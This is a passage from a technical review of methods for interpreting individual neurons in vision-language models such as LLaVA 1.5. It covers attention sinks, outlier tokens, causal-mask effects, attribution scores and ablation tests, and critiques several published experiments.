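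Jiang and colleagues also moved the outliers to an extra token outside the image, which needs no retraining. The same method could be used to check maps in a vision-language model. If a bright background patch goes dark after the move, its brightness came from the outlier rather than from the background.

These neurons are in a vision encoder. Whether similar artefacts appear in a language model's neurons depends on how that model processes the image tokens.

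### Visual attention sinks in the language model

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention whatever the model is processing. In language models it is usually the first token. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that some image tokens are also attention sinks in LLaVA 1.5. The same few patches received high attention whether the word was "knife" or "cup", and most of these patches lay in the background.

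Like the first text token, these patches had large values in channels 1415 and 2533 of the residual stream. Kang and colleagues call a token a sink if either channel is at least 20 times the root mean square of all channels:

$$\max_{d \in \{1415,\,2533\}} \frac{|r_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k} r_k^2}} \geq 20$$

Here $D$ is 4,096, the number of channels in the smaller LLaVA 1.5. Ngnawé and colleagues, by contrast, found no image tokens with very large values in this model. Different criteria may explain the disagreement. At a ratio of 20, one channel holds about 10% of the vector's squared length. In the earlier example of the first token, the ratio was about 55, and the same two channels held almost all of the squared length.

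A patch that attracts attention isn't automatically bright in a neuron map, because attention changes the vectors of the tokens that receive information from the patch, not the patch's own vector. However, the neuron's input is the patch's normalised vector, so the large values do affect the neuron. If it has a large gate weight for channel 1415, its gate value can be high at sink patches in every picture, whatever those patches show.

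When Kang and colleagues stopped text tokens from receiving information from the sink patches, performance hardly changed, whereas blocking the same number of random image tokens clearly lowered it. A neuron's activation at a sink patch would therefore have little direct effect on the answer in LLaVA 1.5.

Current models differ in how many sinks they have. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, studied ten models and counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 100 times its even share of attention and lay outside the object in question. For each model, they report the layer where sinks hold most attention:

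| Model | Language model | Sinks per image | Share of attention to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3 | 3.9 | 66% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3 | 1.5 | 24% |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5 | 0.4 | 2% |
| Pixtral-12B | Mistral | 1.0 | 76% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Gemma 4 | 4.4 | 63% |

The two InternVL models share a vision encoder, so the difference between them suggests that the sinks come mainly from the language model. Removing outliers from the encoder may therefore not be enough to remove the sinks.

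Searching for long vectors isn't enough to find sinks either. It worked for the Qwen3-based models and Pixtral but not reliably for Gemma 4. In every model with sinks, the sinks differed from other image tokens in their keys, the vectors that determine how much attention each token attracts. After subtracting the average image key, the sinks' keys pointed in a similar direction to the key of the text token that receives most attention. The model computes keys from the same residual stream that the neurons read, so neurons that are very active at that text token may also be active at sink patches. A researcher can check this by comparing a neuron's activations at the two.

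Zhang and colleagues removed the sinks by changing only their keys. In four models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and Pixtral, this changed accuracy by at most three percentage points. The image token with the most attention never lay on the object in question before the change, but it did in 16% to 72% of images afterwards, depending on the model. Bright sink patches aren't irrelevant in every model, though. In Gemma 4, the sinks contribute information, and removing them changed the output. Most of Gemma 4's layers limit attention to a window of nearby tokens, so the question's tokens often can't attend to the usual text sink, and image tokens serve as sinks instead.

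### Evidence that object information stays in place

If background tokens held most of the information about objects, removing an object's own tokens would make little difference. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) tested this with LLaVA 1.5 in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. They chose simple COCO photographs with one small target object. To exclude objects the model could guess from the scene, they kept only photographs where the model recognised the object in the original but not after they had covered it with noise.

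They then replaced selected image tokens with an average image vector before the language model processed them. The table shows how often an object the model had identified correctly was no longer identified:

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Describing the image | "Is there a …?" | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's tokens | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| The object's tokens and their neighbours | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
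| Outlier tokens | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |
| Tokens with the highest attribution scores | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random tokens | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Object information is concentrated in and around the object. Replacing the object's tokens alone often wasn't enough, so the adjacent patches matter too. A bright ring of patches around a doughnut may therefore still be a response to the doughnut.

Even after the neighbouring tokens were also replaced, the model still mentioned the object in 28% of descriptions. It had failed to recognise these objects when noise covered them in the photograph. Noise hides the object from the vision encoder, whereas tokens are replaced only after the encoder has spread information about the object to other patches.

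The percentages for LLaVA 1.5 call for some caution because the results for descriptions and yes-or-no questions probably come from about 40 images, not the full dataset of 4,318. All of these results are multiples of 1/39 or 1/41.

A larger experiment supports the main result. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, used 2,248 objects in 1,720 photographs. As a control for guessing, they removed each object from its photograph and filled in the background. They asked the models to list the objects in each picture and measured how often the list included the target:

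| Tokens replaced | LLaVA 1.5 (7B) | LLaVA 1.5 (13B) | InternVL3.5 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 65.3% | 83.3% |
| The object's tokens | 19.4% | 31.4% | 33.2% |
| The object's tokens and two surrounding layers | 10.6% | 12.5% | 20.7% |
| The object's interior only | 55.3% | 65.5% | 81.9% |
| Outlier tokens | 59.5% | 65.0% | 83.4% |

Replacing only the object's interior tokens barely mattered. The tokens along its edge are evidently enough for the model to name it, so information about the whole object is probably present at many of its tokens. A neuron that is bright on a dog's paw could therefore respond to paws or to the whole dog.

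These experiments locate the information that the models need to name objects, but they don't test individual neurons, which may respond to other information, such as the kind of room or the number of objects. For example, Neo and colleagues applied the model's final output step to the vectors at image tokens in earlier layers to find the words closest to them. In a picture of several apples, numbers that may refer to the count appeared at background tokens. The numbers still appeared when the researchers replaced those tokens at the input, so the language model probably produced them itself. A neuron that responds to quantity could therefore be bright on a background patch that contains nothing to count.

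### What the causal mask implies for a map

In LLaVA 1.5, the order of the tokens limits where the information at a patch can come from. Token 300, just below and to the right of the centre, can receive information from the 300 image tokens before it, which cover the twelve rows above and the patches to its left. It receives nothing from the patches to its right or below within the language model. The bottom-right token can receive information from the entire image.

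In a picture with two identical doughnuts, one above the other, the lower doughnut's tokens can therefore receive information from the upper one's, but not the reverse. If a neuron is bright only on the lower doughnut, it might respond to a second doughnut rather than to that particular one. Swapping their positions helps to decide, because a neuron that responds to a second doughnut will still be bright at the lower position.

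When a model uses tiles and a thumbnail, as InternVL3 does, the thumbnail comes last, so its tokens can receive details from the tiles but not the reverse. A neuron may activate on a face in the thumbnail because of details visible only in a tile.

A question placed after the image can't affect the image tokens, so two different questions must produce the same image map, apart from rounding. This can be used to test the code. If the maps differ by more than rounding, either the code has an error or the prompts differ somewhere before the image, such as in the system message, an earlier picture or an earlier turn of the conversation.

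The rule fails in models without a causal mask over the prompt. Google's PaliGemma and the encoder of T5Gemma 2 use full attention over the image and the prompt, so every image token can receive information from the question and from every other patch. Gemma 3 is an intermediate case, in which the tokens of an image can attend to one another in both directions but not to the text after the image.

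Zhang and colleagues use "full attention" for layers whose attention isn't limited to a window of nearby tokens. These layers can still have a causal mask, so readers can't tell from the term alone whether a question can affect the image map.

### What can make a neuron bright at a word

At a word, there are even more possible sources of information, because the text usually comes after the image. A neuron that is bright at "doughnuts" in "a plate of pink frosted doughnuts" might respond to:

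- the word itself;
- the doughnuts in the picture;
- the earlier text, such as "plate" or "frosted";
- the word that the model expects next.

In the last case, the colour can appear one word too early. The neuron might be bright at "frosted" because the model already predicts "doughnuts". To test this, the researcher has to change the words before "frosted", since the causal mask prevents later words from having any effect. After "the bathroom window is made of frosted", the model should predict "glass" instead. If the neuron is still bright at "frosted", it probably isn't responding to a prediction of "doughnuts".

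A picture can change a neuron's activation at a word even when the text is the same. In *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) made 600 pairs of pictures that differ in one element, such as a dog lying on a meadow and a dog lying on a bed. For each picture, they asked LLaVA 1.5 one yes-or-no question that matched the picture and one that didn't, and recorded the neurons' products at the word that differed between the questions. They used only questions that the model answered correctly.

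They divided each neuron's activations into ranges and compared how often they fell into each range when the thing named was present and when it was absent:

$$S = 1 - \sum_k \sqrt{p_k^{\text{present}}\; p_k^{\text{absent}}}$$

Suppose activations fall into only two ranges, low and high. If a neuron's activation is high at 10% of the words for things that are present and 90% of the words for things that are absent, then $S = 1 - 2\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.4$. A neuron with the same distribution in both cases scores 0.

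The highest scores were mainly in the middle layers. These neurons' activations were more alike for two different words naming absent things than for the same word when the thing was in the picture and when it was not. If someone showed the model a picture of a meadow, asked about a bed, and coloured the words of the question by such a neuron's activation, the neuron might seem to respond to furniture. Repeating the question with a picture that contains a bed would reveal the mistake.

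Kim and colleagues then changed 900 of these neurons, about 0.26% of the total:

| Change | Accuracy when the answer is "yes" | Accuracy when the answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 48.0% |
| Selected neurons set to zero | 96.0% | 41.5% |
| Selected neurons doubled | 95.2% | 50.5% |
| Random neurons set to zero | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The neurons help the model to answer "no", but this doesn't prove that they detect absence itself. In these recordings, a word for something absent always occurred in a question that the model went on to answer with "no", so the neurons might partly reflect the coming answer. Captions offer a better test because they don't call for a yes or no. A classifier trained on the neurons' activations reduced invented objects in LLaVA 1.5's captions, but only from 60.0 to 58.6 on the measure used.

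### Interference in maps of output words

Maps of output words have a related problem. They show how strongly the final vector at each patch points towards a given word, such as "fork". That vector combines the contributions of all neurons and attention heads, so the map doesn't show the activity of any one neuron.

*Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a map for "fork" also highlighted areas associated with "plate", which came earlier in the caption. Its supplement shows extremely high values for tokens with little visual meaning, such as "with" and the full stop, sometimes higher than those for objects.

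To correct a word's map, the method subtracts a combination of the maps of earlier words, giving more weight to those most related to it:

$$\text{corrected map} = \max\left(0,\; A_{\text{fork}} - s \sum_k \frac{r_k}{\sum_m r_m} A_k\right)$$

Here $A_k$ is the map of an earlier word, $r_k$ measures that word's relation to "fork", and $s$ is the value that makes the subtracted map fit the original as closely as possible. A filter then removes isolated bright patches.

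For LLaVA 1.5 on COCO captions, the average overlap between an object's map and its outline rose from 23.2% to 27.7%. For function words such as "the" and "is", whose maps should have no bright area, the share of the picture counted as background rose from 43.2% to 61.4%.

Li, Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to interference from earlier words. But in a model with a causal mask, words in the answer can't change the vectors at the image tokens, so the uncorrected map for "fork" would be the same if "plate" had never appeared in the answer. The overlap must come from the image vectors and the two words' output weights, for example because forks and plates often occur together.

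This makes the correction harder to interpret. If the model partly recognises forks by the plates next to them, an accurate map should include the plate, and subtracting it hides part of what the model used. Maps that follow an object's outline get higher overlap scores whether or not the model used those patches. The same problem applies to neuron maps if a researcher removes brightness that looks out of place.

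### Tests for patches

The most direct test is to move the object. A researcher can cut out the doughnut, paste it elsewhere and fill the gap it left. A researcher can also remove the object, as Sato and Takagi did, or swap it for something similar, such as a bagel.

The expected results differ between explanations:

| Change | The neuron responds to doughnuts at their own patches | It responds to doughnuts through an outlier token in the background | It is bright at one position in every picture |
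|---|---|---|---|
| Move the doughnut | The bright area moves with it | The bright area may stay in the background | No change |
| Remove it from the photograph | The bright area disappears | The bright area disappears | No change |
| Replace its tokens after the encoder | The bright area disappears | The bright area remains | No change at other patches |
| Swap it for a bagel | Depends on how specific the neuron is | Depends on how specific the neuron is | No change |

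Replacing the object's tokens after the encoder can separate the first two explanations, but removing the object from the photograph can't, because the bright area should disappear under either explanation. Edits can also shift the outlier tokens, so it is best to repeat the test with several positions and backgrounds.

Shuffling the image tokens before they enter the language model separates the effect of a token's content from that of its position. High activations that move with the tokens depend mainly on the content the encoder gave those tokens, while activations that stay at the same places in the sequence depend more on position or on earlier tokens. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled all image tokens to test whole models, LLaVA 1.5 named objects about as well as before, though individual neurons may be more sensitive to shuffling.

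Another option is to give the language model a single image token, as *Beyond Intermediate States* (2025) does to find out what information one token contains. If the neuron is still active at that token, the information it responds to didn't come from other image tokens within the language model. However, the image encoder may have already added information from the rest of the picture to that token.

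### Comparing with an average map

A neuron that is always bright in the bottom-right corner is easy to recognise by averaging its maps over many pictures. The researcher can then subtract the average at each position $t$ from the map of picture $n$:

$$\tilde{a}_t^{(n)} = a_t^{(n)} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N} a_t^{(m)}$$

Suppose a neuron has a value of 5 in the corner of a picture and 4 on a doughnut. Over 1,000 pictures, its average is 4.8 in the corner and 0.3 at the doughnut's position. Subtracting these averages leaves 0.2 in the corner and 3.7 on the doughnut.

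All the pictures need the same patch grid, and their subjects should vary in position. Photographers often put food in the centre, so a neuron that responds to food can have a high average activation there even if position itself has no effect on it.

Outlier tokens and sinks change position from picture to picture, so this subtraction leaves most of their brightness. To check for their effect, a researcher can make a comparison like the one Jiang and colleagues made, between the neuron's average activation at outlier or sink patches and its average at random other patches. If the neuron is much more active at the unusual patches in pictures of all kinds, brightness there is weak evidence of what a particular picture contains.

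### Tests for words

The basic test for words is to keep the text the same and change the picture. For example, the doughnut text can be run with its own picture, a picture of a street, and no picture. The full text must be supplied each time, because otherwise the model would write a different description.

If "doughnuts" is equally bright every time, the picture isn't needed to activate the neuron. If the word is bright only with the doughnut picture, the neuron depends on the picture, though perhaps only in combination with the word. If the word is brighter with the street picture, the neuron may respond to a mismatch, like those Kim and colleagues found.

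The opposite test keeps the picture and changes the text. In "the street has no doughnuts", the word remains but the earlier text is different. In "a plate of pink frosted cakes", the earlier text remains but the word is different. Combining both texts with both pictures gives four cases, which also show whether the neuron needs the picture and the word together:

| | Doughnut picture | Street picture |
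|---|---|---|
| "doughnuts" | 6 | 1 |
| "cakes" | 1 | 0 |

In this made-up example, neither the word nor the picture alone activates the neuron strongly. A map of the original photograph and its description would show only the activation of 6, which a reader could easily mistake for a response to the word alone.

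## Does a strongly active neuron affect the model's answer?

Even if a neuron clearly responds to the doughnuts at the patches that show them, the model might write the same answer without that neuron. A neuron map shows activations but doesn't measure their effect on the answer. An activation at a patch affects the answer only through the neuron's output vector, the later layers, and the attention that carries information from that patch to the end of the text.

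To estimate a neuron's effect on the model's answer, researchers multiply its activation by a gradient, multiply the activation by the neuron's output weights for a particular word, or change the neuron and rerun the model. These three methods often select different neurons in different layers, and some published tests provide weaker evidence than they seem to.

### From a patch to a word in the answer

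At every token, a neuron adds its activation times its output vector to the residual stream. If the output vector is short, or nothing in the later layers responds to its direction, even a high activation has little effect on the answer. Later blocks can also cancel what the neuron added, as the depletion neurons described by Gerstner and Schütze do.

A neuron's effect on the answer also depends on the token at which it is active. The model computes the next word from the residual stream of the last token, so whatever a neuron adds at an image token can affect the answer only if attention in later layers carries it there. No attention follows the MLP block of the last layer, so a neuron in that block can be extremely active on the patches showing doughnuts and have no effect on the answer through that activity. The same neuron can directly raise the score of the word "doughnuts" when it is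 active at the last token, but a map of its activations over the picture would not show this.

### Gradient times activation

*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) studies GPT-J, a 28-layer text-only language model that receives images through a linear projector. The image encoder, BEIT, was trained on images alone. The projector was then trained on captioned images while GPT-J stayed frozen. Each image is represented by 196 tokens in a 14 by 14 grid.

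For neuron $j$ at patch $p$, they estimate the contribution to a word $c$ as:

$$g_{j,p,c} = a_{j,p}\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial a_{j,p}}$$

Here $y_c$ is the score the model gives the word before it turns scores into probabilities, and $c$ is the first noun in the caption. The gradient is the change in that score per unit of activation. It includes the effects of all later layers, and a single backward pass through the model gives it for every neuron and patch. If a neuron has an activation of 3 at a patch and the gradient is 0.02, switching the neuron off there should lower the word's score by about 0.06. (Schwettmann and colleagues call the number they use the "pre-activation output", so it may be the value before GELU. Zero means that the neuron is off in either case.)

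The estimate assumes that the score changes in a straight line as the activation falls to zero. Suppose the score of "horse" rises by 1 as the activation goes from 0 to 2 and then stays level. At an activation of 6, the gradient is zero, so the estimate is also zero, although switching the neuron off would lower the score by 1. Schwettmann and colleagues call their estimate "a rough heuristic".

The highest scores tend to fall on very few patches. For several pictures, the supplement lists the 20 highest-scoring combinations of neuron and patch. In one picture, where most of the listed neurons promote words about vehicles, 19 of the 20 combinations are at the same patch, and in another picture 15 are. A heatmap of the same neurons' activations could cover a whole car, though the caption may depend mostly on their activity at one patch.

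To test the scores, they switched off neurons in order of score and measured the probability of the noun. With 6,400 neurons off, or 1.4% of the total, it fell by 80% on average. Switching off as many random neurons from the same layers left it largely unchanged. The captions changed as well:

| Neurons switched off | Picture of a surfer | Picture of a cake |
|---|---|---|
| None | a man surfing on a wave | a cake with a message written on it |
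| 50 with the highest scores | a man in a kayak on a lake | no change |
| 800 with the highest scores | a man in a kayak | a cake |
| 6,400 with the highest scores | a girl in the water | the day |
| 6,400 random | no change | no change |

Switching off the top 50 changed the caption in five of the eight examples in the supplement, sometimes only slightly.

This is good evidence that the selected neurons matter as a group, but much weaker evidence about any one of them, because the 80% drop required switching off thousands. Random neurons are also a weak comparison, since many are probably barely active on the picture. A stricter test would switch off neurons that are just as active but have low scores. If that had little effect, it would show that the score adds information beyond activation.

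In all 12 COCO categories tested, masks of the high-scoring neurons' highest activations overlapped with the object's outline better than those of random neurons from the same layers. So neurons that matter for naming an object tend to be strongly active on it, but other neurons may also be strongly active there without affecting the name the model gives.

### Activation at the last token times output weights

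Pan and colleagues avoid gradients by looking only at the last token, where the model chooses the next word. Because the residual stream is a sum, the word's score is also a sum, with one term for each neuron. Let $\mathbf{e}_c$ be the word's row in the vocabulary matrix, which turns the final vector into word scores. Without the final normalisation:

$$y_c \approx \mathbf{e}_c\cdot\mathbf{r}_{\text{start}} + \sum_{\text{layers}} \mathbf{e}_c\cdot\text{attention output} + \sum_{\text{layers}}\sum_j a_j\,(\mathbf{e}_c\cdot\mathbf{v}_j)$$

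Here $\mathbf{r}_{\text{start}}$ is the last token's vector as it enters the first layer. The contribution score of neuron $j$ is its own term in the last sum:

$$s_{j,c} = a_j\,(\mathbf{e}_c\cdot\mathbf{v}_j)$$

If one neuron has an activation of 20 but its output vector hardly points towards "church", with a dot product of 0.001, its score is 0.02. Another neuron with an activation of 4 and a dot product of 0.5 has a score of 2.

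The score counts only direct contributions at the last token. It leaves out neurons that are active on the picture and affect the answer through attention, and neurons that affect it by activating other neurons. In a gated model, the score can also have the wrong sign if the researcher uses the gate output instead of the product.

The two methods find neurons in different layers partly because they score different things. Schwettmann and colleagues score activity at image tokens, which can affect the answer only through attention in later layers, and most of the neurons they find are in layers 5 to 10 of 28. Pan and colleagues score direct contributions at the last token, and find most of their neurons in the higher layers. The models differ too, but the methods would probably find neurons in different layers even in the same model.

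It also limits what the heatmaps by Pan and colleagues can show. They choose neurons by their activation at the last token, then map the same neurons' activations over the picture. Several of the chosen neurons in LLaVA, including the top ones for "clock" and "girl" in their examples, are in layer 39, the last of 40. Nothing such a neuron adds at the image patches reaches the caption, even though its map may fit the clock perfectly.

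### The most active neurons

As a baseline, Pan and colleagues picked the neurons with the highest activations at the last token. They then listed the ten vocabulary entries that each neuron's output vector promotes most.

For a picture of a church, LLaVA's most active neuron promotes an empty string, "1", a hyphen, a line break and an opening bracket. The second promotes "arin", "Kennedy" and "dy". The neuron with the highest contribution score promotes "church", "Church", "churches" and the German "Kirche" and "Kirchen". Pan and colleagues measured the similarity between nouns in the captions and the promoted entries over 1,000 photographs. With BERTScore, a measure based on a language model's vectors, they got:

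| Neurons chosen by | LLaVA | InstructBLIP | mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation | 0.236 | 0.626 | 0.360 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.652 | 0.339 | 0.620 |
| Contribution score | 0.794 | 0.726 | 0.730 |

The first row shows that even at the token where the model picks the word, the most active neurons mostly promote something else. In the last row, the finding that neurons with high contribution scores promote similar words is partly circular. The score contains the dot product of the output vector and the word, so it is higher for neurons whose output vector promotes that word.

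A very high activation can also make up for a weak match between a neuron and a word. Neuron 212 in layer 39, which promotes "1" and a hyphen, is among the top four contributors to "dirt" and "fence" in one caption and to "fists" in another. We can probably learn little about any of those things from it.

"Fence" and "fists" share three of their top four neurons, although they have little in common except the first letter. Pan and colleagues score only the first piece of a noun that has several word pieces, and the tokenizer probably splits both words after "f". Similarly, the top neuron for "toy" promotes "to" and "To", and the top neuron for "flytrap" promotes "FI", "fo" and "fig". These neurons contribute to the spelling of the answer, so a good explanation of the top neuron for "toy" would not mention toys, and a map of where one of these neurons activates might look meaningless.

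Other results are more encouraging. Pan and colleagues took five pictures that contain the same thing, such as a dog, and counted how many of the top 100 neurons by contribution score all five had in common. The share was over 20% in LLaVA and mostly over 40% in InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2. When neurons were ranked by gradient times activation instead, the share was mainly under 10% in LLaVA, under 30% in InstructBLIP and under 20% in mPLUG-Owl2. Some of the overlap under the contribution score is expected, because the score uses the same output weights for the word in every picture.

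### Shuffling the patches

In another test, Pan and colleagues randomly shuffled the image tokens before they entered the language model and selected the neurons again. For each noun that appeared in both captions, they calculated how many of the top $k$ neurons stayed the same:

$$r_k = \frac{|S_k \cap S'_k|}{|S_k|}$$

Here $S_k$ and $S'_k$ are the top $k$ neurons before and after shuffling. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023) concluded in the first version of *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer* that shuffling has little impact on which neurons the method selects. The ratios were higher than with gradient times activation.

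For a picture of a flowering tree in a field, the top four neurons were the same for all six nouns. But for a picture of a girl in a doorway, only one of the top four neurons for "doorway" remained.

The test includes only nouns that the model wrote both before and after shuffling, so it doesn't show that these neurons recognise an object wherever it is. To write "tree", the model has to raise the score of "tree", and it may use many of the same neurons to do so whatever led it to that word. The same neurons might also appear if the model had only read about a tree. To find out whether a neuron follows an object, a researcher has to compare its activations at the image tokens before and after shuffling, but the contribution score doesn't use those activations.

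### What a change to the neuron tests

Running the model with a changed neuron avoids the approximations in both scores. However, different changes test different things. At one token, the neuron's contribution is $a\mathbf{v}$, and each intervention alters it by a different amount:

| Intervention | Change in what the neuron adds | Depends on its activation? | Depends on its output vector? |
|---|---|---|---|
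| Set the activation to zero | $-a\mathbf{v}$ | Yes | Yes |
| Replace it with its average $\bar{a}$ | $(\bar{a}-a)\mathbf{v}$ | Yes | Yes |
| Add a random number $\epsilon$ to the activation | $\epsilon\mathbf{v}$ | No | Yes |
| Add a random vector $\mathbf{n}$ to the output vector | $a\mathbf{n}$ | Yes | No |

Only the first two remove something the neuron contributed. Replacing the activation with its average is usually the fairer test, because zero can be unusual for a neuron that is always somewhat active.

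Pan and colleagues used the last method in the table. For each noun, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the output vectors of the top five neurons. LLaVA had captioned one picture "a tree with many branches and leaves, set against a blue sky". When they added noise to the neurons for "sky", the caption no longer mentioned the sky. When they added it to the neurons for "branches", the model produced a string of meaningless word pieces. Adding noise to five random neurons did not change the caption.

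The added noise vector has about 5,120 random coordinates, so its length is about $0.5 \times \sqrt{5{,}120} \approx 36$. Weights in models of this size are usually a few hundredths or less. With weights of around 0.02, the original output vector would have a length of about 1.4, so the sum would be almost entirely noise.

The neuron's original contribution therefore hardly matters in this test. Adding noise to any five neurons that are highly active at the right tokens would add large random vectors to the residual stream, and might well break the caption. Randomly chosen neurons don't have this effect if they are nearly off, because the model multiplies the noise by an activation close to zero. Pan and colleagues did not run the same test on the most active neurons, which they had already identified for their baseline. If noise in those neurons did the same damage, the test would show only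 that the selected neurons are active.

### Editing a word

Pan and colleagues also replaced the random vector with a calculated one. To make the model write "monkey" instead of "cat", they adjusted the output vectors of the top five neurons for "cat" one at a time. For each neuron, they searched for a new output vector $\mathbf{v}'$ that minimises:

$$a\,(\mathbf{e}_{\text{cat}}\cdot\mathbf{v}' - \mathbf{e}_{\text{monkey}}\cdot\mathbf{v}') + \beta\,\lVert \mathbf{v}'-\mathbf{v}\rVert$$

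The first part rewards raising the score of "monkey" above that of "cat", and the second keeps the change small. LLaVA's caption "a white cat sleeping in a tree" became "a white monkey sleeping in a tree".

The researchers also used a picture of a bird on a beach to edit the model so that it would say "cat" instead of "bird". The edited model then described a different bird, standing in a puddle, as a cat sitting in a puddle. Its caption for a river without birds stayed the same. Some other edits went wrong, such as one that made the model describe a small white dog as "a white bag bag bag".

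The bird example is better evidence than the noise. It suggests that the edited neurons are active when the model is about to write "bird" in either picture, and much less active when it describes the river. But the researchers chose the new output vector, so writing "cat" into those neurons works whether or not they were important for "bird" before the edit. The result also doesn't show whether the neurons are active on the bird's patches, since the edit relies on their activation at the last token.

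### Removing the object from the picture

Sato and Takagi start from activations at image tokens, which makes their method the closest to a neuron map. They used MiniGPT-4 and 90 COCO photographs, three for each of 30 kinds of object. For each photograph, they selected neurons in two steps:

1. They removed the object with inpainting, which fills the gap from the surrounding pixels, and kept the neurons whose activation at one or more image tokens had been higher with the object by more than a threshold.
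2. They calculated activation times gradient for the object's name, and kept only the neurons that also exceeded a second threshold.

The first step finds neurons that respond to the object or to something that disappears with it. The second discards those that seem to have little influence on the word. Sato and Takagi set both thresholds by hand for each photograph. They used only photographs where the model named the object before it was removed but not afterwards.

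To test the neurons, they added noise to their activations at all image tokens and had the model write new captions. One score is the share of captions that no longer named the target object. The other, retention, is the share of captions for pictures of other objects that still named those objects. For comparison, they selected equally many neurons with each of the two older scores, averaged over the image tokens. These are the averages over all objects and noise levels, with the last column calculated from the other two:

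| Method | Target suppressed | Other objects retained | Target suppressed minus other objects lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and Takagi | 0.771 | 0.696 | 0.467 |
| Schwettmann and colleagues | 0.746 | 0.374 | 0.120 |
| Pan and colleagues | 0.372 | 0.735 | 0.107 |

The last column shows how specific the damage is. Adding noise to the neurons found by Schwettmann and colleagues' method removed the target from 75% of captions, but also removed 63% of the other objects. With the neurons found by Sato and Takagi's method, the figures were 77% and 30%. When Sato and Takagi added noise to the neurons for a bed, the model still described the wooden floor and the window but no longer mentioned the bed.

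Requiring a neuron's activation to change when the object disappears therefore seems to help a lot. The same requirement makes sense when reading a neuron map.

### Why the comparison is unfair to Pan and colleagues

The original score by Pan and colleagues uses the activation at the last token. Sato and Takagi instead averaged the activation over the image tokens, and the neurons selected by this score were heavily concentrated in the final layer. They then added noise at the image tokens, but in the final layer, noise added there can't affect the answer, however strong it is.

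The low suppression score of 0.372 is therefore partly a result of the test's design, because noise in the final layer has an effect only if it is added at the last token. The comparison shows that the neurons active at the image tokens can differ from those that directly influence the answer. It doesn't show that the low-scoring neurons have little to do with the object, which would require a test with noise at the last token.

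### Noise far outside the normal range

The noise was also extremely large. Sato and Takagi used random noise with a standard deviation of 40, 80 or 120, while the thresholds they list for a change in activation range from 0.8 to 2.5. The smallest standard deviation is 16 times the highest threshold, and the largest is 150 times the lowest. Some neurons will have changed by more than the threshold, but the noise probably still pushed most of them far outside their normal range.

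The noise test adds and subtracts huge multiples of the neuron's output vector at every image token, including those that show the floor, rather than removing the neuron's response to a bed. As the table of interventions shows, the size of this change doesn't depend on how active the neuron was. A neuron that was never active on a bed could therefore pass the test if its output vector disrupted the model's output of the word "bed".

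Very strong noise can also break the caption. For a picture of a bear, noise in the neurons selected by Schwettmann and colleagues' method made the model write a long row of the letter R, which counts as successful suppression because it doesn't contain "bear". At the highest noise level, noise in these neurons suppressed the bear in 92% of captions, but the captions retained none of the other objects. For a picture of a bed, the caption broke down into repetitions of "Bed Bath and Bed Bath", which is wrongly scored as a failure to suppress because it still contains "bed".

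The retention score detects much of this damage, and the neurons Sato and Takagi selected score well on it. But retention also fell as the noise increased, from 0.83 to 0.68 for the neurons selected for a bed. Without a comparison with random neurons, it is unclear how much of this drop would occur with any set of neurons at the same noise level.

Replacing the neurons' activations in the original photograph with those from the inpainted one would be a simpler experiment and give a clearer answer. It would undo exactly the change that led to the neurons' selection and keep every activation in its normal range. If the model stopped mentioning the bed, the neurons' response to the bed would be necessary for the answer. If the model kept mentioning it, the neurons' maps might still be correct, but other neurons would be enough for the model to name the bed.

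### Neurons with dark maps

The opposite question is whether the model needs neurons that are never very active. Neurons of the "unknown" type, for example, mostly have dark maps. Xu and colleagues removed neurons with weak responses and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing equally many random neurons:

| Share of neurons removed | Weakly responding neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
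| None | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| 3.2% | 64.1 | 62.9 |
| 14.6% | 58.9 | 54.3 |

Removing the weakly responding neurons lowered the score by 1.5 points at the smaller share and 6.7 at the larger. Removing random neurons lowered it by 2.7 and 11.3. Both drops for the weakly responding neurons were a little under 60% of the random ones, so these neurons are less important than average, but the model clearly uses them.

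In image classifiers, many weak activations together had more effect than the few strongest. A small activation can also matter if the neuron's output vector is long, but a map scaled to the neuron's own maximum doesn't show that length. A neuron with a dark map may therefore still affect the model's answer.

The random baseline should be averaged over several selections, because one unlucky selection could make random removal look much worse than it usually is. The model relies on very large values at the first token, which are produced by certain early neurons. A random selection of 14.6% of the neurons has a 14.6% chance of including any particular one of these.

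### Replacing the computation at image tokens

Before studying single neurons, a researcher can test whether a layer's processing of the image affects the model's answer at all. *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* does this by replacing a layer's output with the average for each kind of token.

Replacing a layer's output at every image token with the same average removes the differences between patches that a neuron map shows. If the model still answers the question correctly, the answer didn't depend on the exact pattern of any neuron in that layer, even if some of the maps closely follow the doughnuts in the image. In the last layer, replacing the output at the image tokens can never change the next word.

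The result applies only to the questions in the test. A layer that makes no difference to "Is there a doughnut?" might still be needed to count the doughnuts or to read the price on a label. Two neighbouring layers might also do the same work, in which case replacing either one would not affect the answer but replacing both would. It therefore makes sense to replace several layers together as well as one at a time.

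If the accuracy falls, the researcher still doesn't know which neurons are responsible, since the average replaces the output of thousands of them. The researcher can then replace the activations of the neuron being studied with their average, first at the bright patches and then at an equal number of other patches. In the doughnut picture, the bright area matters for the answer if the first change lowers the score of "doughnuts" clearly more than the second. One neuron among 352,256 will often have too small an effect to change the word, so the score is a better measure than the answer.
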